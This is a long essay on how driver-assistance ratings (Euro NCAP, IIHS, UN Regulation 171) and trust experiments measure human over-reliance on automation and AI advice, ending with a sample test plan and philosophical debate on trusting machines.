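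To assess driving collaboration, the laboratory steers the car within its lane at 72 km/h, as if to avoid a pothole, and measures the force needed with lane centring on and off. It then repeats the test with a partial lane change. A driver who has to fight the car may leave the steering to it. The example car needs 50% more turning force with the system on, which earns 3 points out of 5. It earns the other 20 points because its steering assistance continues during the pothole manoeuvre and resumes after a lane change.

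The final calculation includes what Euro NCAP calls the balance principle:

$$\text{total}=\min(\text{driver engagement},\ \text{vehicle assistance})+\text{safety backup}$$

The example car scores 82 + 75 = 157, which earns it a "Good" grade. The thresholds are 100 points for "Entry", 120 for "Moderate", 140 for "Good" and 160 for "Very good". Better steering would not raise the car's grade, because driver engagement is the lower of the two scores. This rule makes sense if drivers pay less attention the more a car does for them.

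Changing the name to "Highway Assist" would raise the total to 162 and the grade to "Very good", even though the car and its warnings would be the same. Euro NCAP reasons that information shapes drivers' expectations, so the new name might make them more careful, but no part of the test checks whether it does. Euro NCAP also awards more points for the name (10) than for detecting phone use (8).

### Does the grade measure reliance?

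The grade measures the car's safeguards. The only driver in the tests is a professional who looks away on cue, so the tests don't measure how often ordinary owners look away or how they respond to warnings. Two models that warn equally quickly would get the same points for driver monitoring, even if owners of one look up and keep watching the road while owners of the other learn to use their phones until the warning sounds.

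Two parts of the procedure come closer to measuring real driver behaviour. Manufacturers can submit evidence that their own strategies keep drivers engaged, although the protocol doesn't specify a study for them to run. Euro NCAP also has test drivers note irrelevant warnings on public roads, and it can withhold points if drivers are likely to find a feature seriously unacceptable. This is useful because people may switch off a system that annoys them, but it relies on test drivers' judgement.

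Even perfect gaze detection may not show what a driver is doing. In Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*, Euro NCAP's Palao says drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving could be watching a film on a phone mounted on the steering wheel while seeming to look at the road. The 2026 protocol gives points for detecting a phone in several such positions, but a driver can also look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

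The cars could supply much of the missing data. A car that classifies distraction already records some of its owner's behaviour, so a manufacturer could report how much time owners spend looking away with assistance on and off. A tester would have to compare the same owners on similar roads, because people may save assistance for easy motorways where looking away is less dangerous. The tester would also need gaze data rather than the number of warnings, because the car may allow longer glances when assistance is on. A large difference would not prove over-reliance, but it would provide evidence about reliance in ordinary use, which tests with scripted glances cannot.

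### The American ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that publishes vehicle ratings, has a similar test. Under IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a staff member turns on the automation at about 45 mph, looks down at the centre of the steering wheel and holds a foam block the size of a phone in both hands. For a good rating in attention reminders, the car must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown. Testers repeat most procedures three times and use the worst result.

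IIHS adds up penalty points from seven categories. A total of 0 to 9 is good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal and 50 or more poor. The following totals come from applying these penalties to the category ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| Category | Lexus Teammate | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Attention reminders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
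| Emergency procedures | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Automated lane changes | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Restarting after a stop | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared steering | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety features, such as seat belts | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total** | **21** | **46** | **73** |
| **Rating** | **Acceptable** | **Marginal** | **Poor** |

Ford's system monitored the driver better than the other two, but it got the worst overall rating because of the 50 points for safety features. Without that category, it would have had 23 points, almost the same as the Lexus. IIHS has good reason to penalise a car that lets people use automation without a seat belt, but as a result the overall rating doesn't rank cars by how well they guard against inattention.

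IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards of 14 partial driving automation systems. Only the Lexus system was rated acceptable, while two were marginal and 11 were poor. In each category, at least one system did well, which suggests that manufacturers could fix most of the faults with existing technology.

Carmakers have less incentive to earn a good safeguard rating than the publicity suggests. The criteria in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, but not that rating, so a car can win the institute's highest award regardless of what its automation lets the driver do. Euro NCAP, by contrast, gives a car with assisted driving no driver-monitoring points towards its star rating unless it earns at least half the points for driver monitoring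 and at least half for driving collaboration.

IIHS also studies ordinary drivers, but separately from its ratings. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, researchers showed car owners a video of the shared-steering test and checked whether they understood how their own cars would respond. Such research can justify including a safeguard in the ratings, but it can't show that a newly rated car's version of that safeguard works.

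### UN Regulation 171

Manufacturers can sell a car with a poor rating, but they need official approval to sell it in countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation came into force on 22 September 2024 and covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays in charge. It sets requirements for approving these systems and monitoring them in operation.

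A UN working party has since backed the *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which would strengthen the monitoring of disengaged drivers, but would also let cars start manoeuvres themselves on roads other than motorways and, at times, stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A related proposal would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

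According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that the other changes would bring these systems too close to fully automated driving. This concern about over-reliance is reasonable, because a driver whose car changes lanes unprompted and lets them take their hands off the wheel has little day-to-day evidence that it needs their attention. The amendments also provide for checks on cars already in use, so regulators could test this concern by requiring manufacturers to report how drivers' attention changes over their first months with the new functions.

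### Should a standard limit over-reliance?

The half-marks rule, which Euro NCAP says is meant "to prevent overreliance", is the closest of these requirements to a numerical limit on over-reliance, but it applies to the car's score. The example car passes with 14 points out of 25 for driver monitoring, although it can't detect phone use at all. A limit on people's over-reliance would be a rule such as "no more than 30% of users may follow a planted error".

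The case for a numerical limit on how many of a system's errors users accept is that, without one, it is hard to establish that a company has failed its duty. A hospital can buy an AI adviser whose maker has promised "effective oversight", and nobody can say whether doctors who accept half of its errors meet that standard. A limit would let the hospital compare products and give engineers a target. It could be useful without being exactly right. Legal alcohol limits for drivers differ between countries, and no driver becomes dangerous at precisely the limit, but police can enforce a number more consistently than a duty to "remain aware" of the effects of alcohol.

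Vehicle safety ratings already use time limits that are partly conventions, as the difference between IIHS and Euro NCAP shows. A car that warns a distracted driver after nine seconds meets IIHS's first deadline for a good rating in attention reminders but misses Euro NCAP's. At 45 mph, the car would travel about 180 metres in that time. Both limits still give manufacturers a reason to make warnings earlier.

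A limit on human behaviour is harder to justify, because the result depends so much on how testers define and produce it. The driver who judged photographs of icy roads had an over-reliance rate of 11.8% to 62.5%, depending on the formula. A manufacturer could also plant errors so obvious that almost anyone would reject them. And people can meet the limit by always ignoring the system, even when it is right.

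The rate also leaves out how often the system is wrong. Suppose a standard allows people to follow at most 50% of a system's errors:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 100 |
| Share of errors that people follow | 80% | 20% |
| Errors followed per 1,000 decisions | 0.8 | 20 |
| Meets the 50% limit? | No | Yes |

System B passes even though its users act on 25 times as many errors. If the errors are equally harmful, the standard would push a hospital towards the more dangerous product.

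These objections still allow a limit for one well-defined task, though not a single limit for all AI systems. Regulators could specify the planted errors, the formula and the kind of participant, and keep the errors secret until the test. They could then limit how many errors participants act on per 1,000 decisions and, separately, how much correct advice participants reject. The limits should be lower where mistakes do more harm, as Stanton and Jensen's division by risk implies.

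The number of participants needed would be manageable. If 12 of 60 people followed a planted error, the true rate could be from about 12% to 32%, so a company could not show that it met a 30% limit. If 20 of 100 did, the range would be about 13% to 29%, and the company could show that it met the limit. Although 100 people is a large sample for a trust experiment, it is small for a product that thousands will use. The participants would also have to resemble those users. A car company could easily recruit 100 of its own engineers, but their results would reveal very little about how its customers behave.

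## Threats to the validity of trust experiments

Several faults, such as testing engineers instead of customers, can invalidate a whole study even when the researchers score each decision carefully. Many of these faults bias results in a predictable direction, so readers can often tell whether an experiment has overstated or understated how much people will rely on a system.

### Too little at stake

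Trust, as usually defined, requires having something to lose. Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions and found 12 studies in which participants had nothing at stake, not even game points. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences, such as money or a forced wait, and only four deducted money for mistakes. Most relied on virtual harm, which participants may not take seriously. Participants in one simulated evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

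Low stakes tend to inflate reliance, because doing the task oneself takes effort and following the system doesn't. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts an AI's answer whenever

$$P_{\text{AI}}\ \ge\ P_{\text{H}}-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Here $P_{\text{AI}}$ and $P_{\text{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of the person's effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for success and $\beta$ is the penalty for failure.

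An experiment with low stakes can record over-reliance in a passenger who knows exactly how unreliable the car is. Suppose the passenger succeeds on 85% of simulated mountain trips and the car on 60%, and that driving takes effort the passenger values at $0.30 per trip. If success earns $0.50 and failure costs $0.50, the passenger does best to leave the automation on whenever its success rate is above 85% − 30% = 55%, which this car's is. If the stakes are $5 each way, the threshold rises to 82% and the passenger should drive.

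Participants also have to keep the stakes in mind. Marcoccia and colleagues announced the payments once in their second study, and money did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. In the third study they repeated the payment rules before every question, and money led people to decline more often, with or without AI. They had also stopped asking for confidence ratings, so the reminders may not be the only cause.

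Most researchers set payments by rule of thumb. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that online workers made with AI. Bonuses appeared in 52, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the payments had mixed results. One found that rewards changed over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model.

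The best remedy is to run a pilot, find out how much effort the task takes, and set the stakes high enough that the right choice is still worth that effort. In an experiment with 180 participants, Holstein and colleagues offered two of three groups extra pay for correct answers they worked out alone. Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose when the bonus applied only where the AI was unsure, but when it applied to every case, people chased it at the expense of accuracy. An employer could use the targeted bonus, but a tester shouldn't, because paying people to do without the system changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

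### Participants and systems unlike the real ones

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and half of the 22 listed this as a limitation. In 49 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, participants generally had no experience with the system or the task.

Experiments with novices probably overstate over-reliance among trained staff. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as tasks get harder, and the more experienced dermatologists in an earlier example relied on AI less. But expertise may also change what people respond to. *Understanding Is Key* describes a study of expert rail signallers using real automation during normal operations that only partly replicated laboratory findings. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who seldom did mainly in how well they understood the automation,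 and less in how reliable or competent they thought it was. This may be because they all used the same advanced system, so their views of its reliability varied less than they would in an experiment that varied reliability.

When experts are scarce, researchers can develop a test on novices and then check the main result on a small group of the intended users.

Seven of the 22 studies used simulated AI, meaning a script or a hidden person posing as an autonomous system. Simulation lets the experimenter choose every error, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. If a script makes mistakes at random, participants can't learn a pattern, even if the real system has one, such as failing mostly in fog. A good compromise is to record a real system's output, mistakes included, and show every participant the same recording. That works for written advice, but less well for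 a car or a conversation, where the system has to respond to what the person does.

### Short sessions and first impressions

More than a third of the studies in Vereschak and colleagues' review lasted an hour or less, with about 34.5 minutes of actual interaction. How this affects the results depends on how good the system is.

A short test overstates how much people rely on a bad system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that most experiments on persuasion by language models test a first encounter, whereas people use the same chatbot repeatedly. In their study, participants discussed five reasoning questions with the same adviser. Reliance tended to start high and fell only once participants had evidence that the adviser was wrong.

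Repeated conversations did not help participants judge an adviser unless they learned the correct answer after each one. With that feedback, they followed an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. In Vereschak and colleagues' review, 60% of the quantitative studies gave immediate feedback, but a bank employee who approves a loan on an AI's advice may wait years to learn whether it was a mistake. These experiments therefore probably overstate how well people judge advisers at work.

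A short test understates complacency when the system is reliable. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people watched a simulated aviation display for failures while flying by hand, and their monitoring of highly reliable automation got worse as they gained experience. The decline can start within half an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more people caught a single failure that occurred in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than one that occurred in the last ten, though in only two of the three groups.

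Researchers can deal with both errors by holding several sessions on different days and placing the important failure late. Drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' road study needed about five drives before their trust settled, so five is a reasonable minimum.

Experience also complicates comparisons between drives. Ebinger and colleagues always ran the sunny drive before the rainy one. They argue that practice tends to raise trust, so this order would have reduced the drop in trust they found. That is plausible, but giving half the participants the rainy drive first would have settled the question.

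### Guessing the purpose

A driver who is asked "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times in 15 minutes may well suspect that the car is about to do something untrustworthy. Participants who guess what an experiment is about can begin behaving as they think a sensible person should, which in a trust experiment usually means watching the system more closely. Ethics rules can add to the suspicion. Jones and colleagues' consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception, which may have made them more sceptical than ordinary users, even though they relied heavily on the adviser at first.

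A question can also change behaviour without revealing anything. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, the share of "I don't know" answers among participants without AI fell by more than half when the researchers added a confidence rating after each answer, and nearly doubled when they removed it. They suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess.

Researchers can describe the study truthfully but broadly, mix questions about trust with other questions, and avoid asking about trust just before a planned failure. Afterwards, they can ask participants what they thought the study was about and report the results with and without those who guessed correctly. A group that answers no questions until the end would show whether the questions affected the results.

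### Failures that are too rare to study

If an automated driver fails once in 1,000 trips, a tester needs about 10,000 trips to see ten natural failures. A commuter making two trips every day would take almost 14 years to complete them. An experiment with 100 people making ten trips each would have a 37% chance of producing no failure at all.

Testbeds inject failures because real ones are rare. If a system fails once in every 1,000 trips on the road but once in every ten in the experiment, participants may become warier than they would in normal use. The experiment would then understate how often real drivers miss a failure.

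Several experiments that varied how often automation fails support this worry. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes one by May and colleagues. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Bailey found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions and were much worse at noticing failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated every ten minutes.

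People also miss rare events when no automation is involved. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) analysed experiments in which drivers saw a third of a second of dashcam video and said whether it showed a hazard. When drivers got feedback on every answer, they missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often if hazards appeared in 4% of clips instead of 50%. Some of what looks like over-trust in a reliable machine may therefore be a general difficulty with rare events.

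Expecting a hazard also makes people respond faster. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers responded to a well-timed warning in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. These figures come from separate experiments, but 0.28 seconds is so fast that drivers were probably reacting to the sound before they had understood the scene. A testbed where every alarm is real could therefore greatly underestimate takeover times.

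However, in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found that 96 people's detection of failures was mostly the same whether the display they monitored was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. But each person monitored all three displays, so they may have used one strategy throughout. Even the most reliable display was wrong 5% of the time, 50 times as often as a car that fails once in 1,000 trips.

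Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that the error rate had a modest effect when failures were frequent. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool that made one, three or five errors in ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A tool that works 90% of the time is worth up to $0.45, and one that works half the time is worth up to $0.25, but average bids fell only from $0.27 to $0.21. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. But if those doubts had cut the tool's value by 40% in every group, average bids should have fallen from $0.27 to $0.15.

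The larger change may come when failures become very rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation's only errors were one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the missed target, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who didn't. A tester using only a questionnaire would have recorded the rise without learning that those participants had missed the errors.

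The most realistic design exposes each participant to one failure after a long run of good performance and uses only their response to that failure, since people become more cautious after experiencing one. Each person therefore supplies only one data point, so the tester needs many people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a paper on visual search, examines whether extra planted targets can keep people alert. Planted targets may make airport screening safer, but in a trust experiment they would bring back the artificial wariness that the single-failure design avoids.

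### Updates and comparisons between studies

Software updates affect reliance scores as well as calibration. Suppose 40 of 100 drivers leave the automated driver on in the mountains, where it succeeds on 60% of trips and they would succeed on 85%. Those 40 are over-relying. If an update raises the car's success rate to 90%, those 40 are now making the right choice and the other 60 are under-relying, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Similarly, the model Marcoccia and colleagues used answered their film questions incorrectly, but newer models answered most of them correctly.

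Users may not notice such a change, especially one for the worse. Tan and colleagues describe "silent reliability degradation", in which a system gives no sign that it has become less reliable and operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors. Testers should therefore keep the log of each decision, along with the software version and final scores. They can then rescore old decisions against the new version's performance for a first estimate until they can test people again. A simulated system doesn't go out of date in this way, but it isn't a product that people can buy.

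Differences between studies also make it hard to combine them. Researchers often pool experiments to get a more precise average, which makes sense only if the experiments measure roughly the same effect. Vereschak and colleagues found 21 trust questionnaires in 32 papers, and laboratories often alter the items. Raees and Papangelis add that tasks may not be comparable across studies. The order of trials can also matter. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that results differed depending on whether people met each level of reliability in a separate block or with the levels mixed together.

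That work also cites evidence that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid. If one study used a 60% reliable aid that lowered accuracy by 5 points and another used a 95% reliable aid that raised it by 5, the pooled effect would be zero, which describes neither aid. Researchers can make comparison easier by publishing every decision and running a shared reference task alongside their own.

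### Replication and preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which stops them from searching the results for something that looks significant. In the preregistered experiments of 2026, simple effects generally held up, but subtler predictions often failed.

Marcoccia and colleagues found in all five of their experiments, including a direct replication, that people who had AI declined to answer far less often. But their prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining failed in all three studies that tested it. Anthis and colleagues confirmed that people bid less for a tool after seeing more errors. They had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids, $0.23 and $0.25, did not differ significantly. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment,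 always-right advisers raised people's confidence in the suggested answer more than advisers who were right half the time, but did not lead people to change their answers significantly more often (p = .086). The larger contrast between helpful and unhelpful advisers appeared with feedback in two experiments and disappeared without it in two.

The original teams ran these repetitions. Independent repetitions are rarer and less reassuring, as the milk plant and rail signaller studies show. We can therefore be fairly confident that people use a system less after seeing it fail, but much less confident about which kinds of failure matter most.

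### A test plan for the automated driver

Suppose the company has improved its automated driver so that it fails on only one flat trip in 1,000, but it still makes a dangerous error on 40% of mountain trips. People who drive the pass themselves make a dangerous error on 15% of trips. The company wants to know whether the car's "flat roads only" display is enough to keep customers safe.

The tester recruits 240 licensed drivers who resemble the car's buyers in age and experience, none of them employees, and randomly assigns them to three groups. Each driver attends four simulator sessions on different days and makes five ten-minute trips in each. That is 200 minutes of driving per person, almost six times the 34.5 minutes reported in Vereschak and colleagues' review.

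| Group | Drivers | Trips 1–19, flat roads | Trip 20, a mountain pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 120 | No failures | Display reads "flat roads only"; if the automation is on, the car drifts slowly towards the barrier at one bend |
| Mountain-ready car | 60 | No failures | Display reads "flat and mountain roads"; the car doesn't fail |
| Frequent failures | 60 | Three failures | Same as the main group |

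At one failure per 1,000 trips, 98% of real owners would also complete their first 19 flat trips without a failure, so the main group's experience before the pass is realistic.

Drivers are free to choose whether to use the automation. They practise with it on and off, and can switch at any time. Nobody tells them to use it, whereas soldiers in most weapons tests are told to use the system being tested. Trips take the same time with the automation on or off.

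Besides their basic pay, drivers start with a $60 bonus. They lose $20 for each dangerous error, whoever is driving, and can earn $1 per trip by answering quiz questions while the automation is on. On a mountain trip, using the automation costs them an average of 40% × $20 − $1 = $7, while driving themselves costs 15% × $20 = $3. Drivers are therefore better off taking the wheel unless they would give up more than $4 to avoid the effort. A pilot study can check whether they would. The tester reminds drivers of these rules before every trip and follows them exactly when paying.

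The simulator logs when drivers use the automation, when they take over and where they look. Drivers fill in the unaltered 12-item Jian scale after the first and third sessions, and the tester scores trust and distrust separately. After the third session, drivers also predict how many of the car's next 100 trips would succeed on each of five types of road, with mountain roads listed third. At the end, they rate how believable the simulation was and say what they thought the study was testing.

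The tester preregisters one main outcome, the share of drivers in the main group for whom the planted failure leads to a dangerous error. Drivers who had already taken the wheel count as having avoided the error, unless they make a dangerous error of their own at that bend. The main analysis includes everyone, even people who guessed the experiment's purpose.

**Pass criterion.** The display passes only if it meets all three conditions, judged by 95% confidence intervals:

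1. In the main group, the upper end of the interval for dangerous errors is below 30%. A result of 25 out of 120 would pass, with an interval of about 15% to 29%. A result of 30 would fail, because the interval would reach 33%.
2. On trip 19, the lower end of the interval for the share of the main group using the automation is above 70%. A result of 96 out of 120 would pass. This stops the company from succeeding by frightening people away from a car that works well on flat roads.
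3. Drivers of the mountain-ready car start the pass with the automation on more often than the main group, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. If the shares were 70% and 50%, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 15 points.

Results from the group with frequent failures don't affect the verdict, but they show how much a conventional test would have distorted it. If 6 of those 60 drivers made a dangerous error, compared with 30 of 120 in the main group, the display would have met the first condition in the conventional test but failed it in the realistic one.

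The plan still has weaknesses. Participants face no real danger, and people who know that researchers are recording them may watch the road more carefully than they would alone. Twenty trips are also far fewer than an owner makes in a year, and Bailey's results suggest that attention would keep slipping. The recording and the small number of trips would both make the display look safer than it is. Because the plan tests one slow failure, its results will be of little use for predicting responses to a sudden one, and a single response per driver isn't enough to tell whether that driver is careful. The 30% limit depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which the experiment can't settle.

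The plan is also slow. Its 960 sessions would take 240 working days on one simulator running four a day, and the company might have replaced the software by then. Three simulators would cut this to 16 weeks. The company would still have to leave the software unchanged until the test ended, and rerun at least the main group after any update that affected how the car handles mountains.

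## Arguments over whether tests should measure trust at all

The company could delete the trust questionnaire from this test plan without changing the result, because all three pass conditions depend on what drivers do. Razin and Alexander acknowledge that some people doubt that trust can be measured, or is useful to measure, in any test. Raees and Papangelis come close to this view, writing that trust measurements don't tell researchers whether people rely on AI appropriately. Still, 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected subjective measures as well as objective ones.

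### The case for leaving trust out

The case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust is hard to define, so two tests of "trust" may measure different attitudes.
2. The trust that people report is a weak guide to how much they rely on a system.
3. Harm comes from what people do with a system, not from how they feel about it.
4. Testers can score reliance and its outcomes directly.
5. So tests should score reliance and outcomes, and leave trust out.

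Trust is hard to define. Razin and Alexander cite a count of more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, find that researchers use the word to mean a judgement of what a system can do, a willingness to rely on it, or the act of relying on it. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) adds that a single trust score is hard to interpret and hard for a designer to act on. But measures of reliance have the same problem, since over-reliance rates depend heavily on the formula used. Disagreement over definitions is a good reason to publish the exact questions and formulas, but not a reason to measure reliance instead of trust.

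The evidence also mostly supports the claim that reported trust predicts reliance weakly, although the correlation varies between tasks. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that even a moderate correlation can mislead. People in the study checked facts with help from an AI, and trust correlated with following its advice at .425 across all participants. But within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlation was negative (−.35 in two groups and a non-significant −.17 in the third). This can happen if the groups that trusted the AI more on average also followed it more, while the more trusting people within each group followed it less. Such ratings might help a designer compare versions of the AI, but a tester who used them to find the most compliant people within a group would pick the wrong ones.

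The claim that only behavior causes harm is nearly true by definition, since a passenger's feelings can't cause a crash unless the passenger acts on them. But it justifies dropping trust measures from tests only if people will behave after the test as they did during it. People who use a system because they were ordered to may behave differently later, and testers can anticipate this only by measuring their attitudes.

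The most contested premise is that testers can score reliance and outcomes directly. They can do this when the correct answer can be checked, such as whether a road is icy, but many tasks have no known correct answer.

In a separate argument, Everett and colleagues warn that research on what raises trust can easily become guidance for designing systems that people trust more, whether or not the systems deserve it. According to Razin and Alexander, technology companies already use trust research to get people to spend more time on their products. This is a convincing argument against trying to raise trust, but researchers can measure trust without trying to raise it.

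### A proposal to look at the whole decision

Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol think scoring reliance has much the same faults as scoring trust. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, from October 2026, they describe a hiker who reaches a fork in heavy fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

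The hiker did well by the usual measures, because the tool deserved trust about distance and the hiker followed its correct advice. But those measures don't show whether the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems from large-world ones. In a small-world problem, such as deciding whether a scanned bag contains a knife, people know the options and the possible outcomes, and could in principle find out any missing probabilities. In a large-world problem, such as deciding whether to change careers, nobody can list everything that might happen, and the goals may be unclear.

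Critics argue that calibrated trust suits small-world problems but that researchers misapply it to large-world ones. Calibrated trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, and it requires the person's goals to stay fixed. But talking to an AI may change what the person wants, and therefore the standard for judging the AI. Researchers often get around this by replacing the real problem with one that has a correct answer, much as an experimenter might ask a hiker only which path is shorter.

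Their alternative is to distinguish three levels at which an AI can help:

- **Choice:** which of the available options is best?
- **Strategy:** how should the person decide?
- **Structure:** which goals, options and criteria matter?

Following an AI's recommendation is called delegating, one of eight strategies that Benk and Sokol take from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Others include following a rule, taking a small reversible step and picking at random. Measuring calibrated trust helps show whether someone should delegate to this AI, but not whether another strategy would be better. Benk and Sokol would instead judge a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate. A tool that helped structure the decision might have asked the hiker whether speed or shelter mattered more.

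They expect the reply that trust calibration just needs better mathematics, such as Guo and colleagues' comparison with a rational decision-maker. They answer that this framework works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it.

The hiker example is weaker than it seems. The tool was trustworthy about distance but gave no evidence about safety, so a hiker who took "shorter" to mean "safer" trusted it too much on the question that mattered. A tester who asked "trust it to do what?" could have found this error. But someone first has to realise that safety is the question, and neither a trust rating nor a reliance score measures whether they have.

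Benk and Sokol also don't supply a test, and they call their hierarchy rudimentary. A tester could begin by having hikers write down their goals before they see the tool, then record how many of those goals they raise with it and whether they consider anything besides the two paths. Outcomes would still be useful. One injury is weak evidence about a decision, but if 1,000 hikers used each of two tools, the number of injuries would be good evidence of which tool led to better decisions. However, some large-world decisions, such as whether to emigrate, are too unlike one another for their outcomes to be counted together.

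### Relying on a machine without trusting it

Some philosophers object that the idea of testing trust in machines is confused. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He accepts that people can have confidence in AI, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does, which are all part of trusting a person. But someone who trusts can also be betrayed, and expects the other party to act out of goodwill or a commitment for which they can be held responsible. Ryan argues that AI doesn't meet these further conditions because it has no goodwill and can't take responsibility.

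Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The staff can rely on him as long as the penalties exist, but they don't trust him. If he began treating them badly, they would be disappointed rather than betrayed. Ryan thinks the same is true of a passenger when a self-driving car fails.

Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy makes it seem human and shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" in a broader sense than Ryan, but accepts that frameworks for trustworthy AI risk making the technology seem human. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. This finding is a reason to worry about AI assistance, but doesn't show that the word "trust"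 makes the problem worse.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, rejects the assumption that people can trust only agents. In one sense of the word, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will work. Someone walking on firm ground thinks about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they examine the ground before every step, so they still rely on it but don't trust it. If ground that seemed firm collapses, they may feel betrayed by it, much as people feel betrayed by their own memory.

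Nguyen presents this as one form of trust alongside trust in people, and doesn't claim that the ground deserves moral blame. So Ryan could be right that nobody can trust a car as they trust a friend, and Nguyen right that people can trust it as they trust the ground. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, challenge Ryan more directly. They argue that an AI system has functions, so there are facts about what it *should* do, and users can hold it to those standards even if it has no goodwill.

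For a tester, Ryan's disagreement with Kelp and Simion is largely about a label. If Ryan is right, the tester can rename the score on the Jian scale "expected reliability" and delete the item "The system has integrity". The other items would still measure an attitude, and the tester would still need to know whether that attitude matched the system's performance. Participants also seem to understand questions about trusting an AI. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

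Nguyen's account makes more practical difference because it ties trust to whether people keep checking. One operator may rate a system as very dependable but check it every time out of habit, while another rates it lower but has stopped thinking about it. The first operator would score higher for trust on a questionnaire about dependability, but the second trusts the system more by Nguyen's account.

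### What a trust measure can add

Testers can't observe how people use a system before anyone has it. Kelp and Simion point out that AI can diagnose some cancers much better than doctors, but that people may be unwilling to rely on it if they don't trust it. Patients who refuse never appear in the system's logs, so a hospital that studied only how users rely on the system would miss them. Asking about trust beforehand could reveal the problem in time to address it. It could also have done so for the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review, who rejected controllers that would have helped them.

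This is a good argument, though attitudes predict adoption imperfectly. Everett and colleagues report that some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, while others call AI untrustworthy and still change their moral judgements on its advice. But before a system is released, attitudes may be the best predictor available, even if they are a weak one.

Trust measures can also help explain why reliance goes wrong. Suppose two operators in a control room accept the same false recommendation. One believes the system, while the other doubts it but has four alarms to deal with. Razin and Alexander describe this second kind of reliance, where people follow a system because they can't handle any more work. Both get the same over-reliance score, but training on the system's limits would help only the first, since the second needs fewer alarms. Trust can explain good behaviour too. A participant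 in *Show me the evidence* wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A log would have recorded the checking but not the reason for it.

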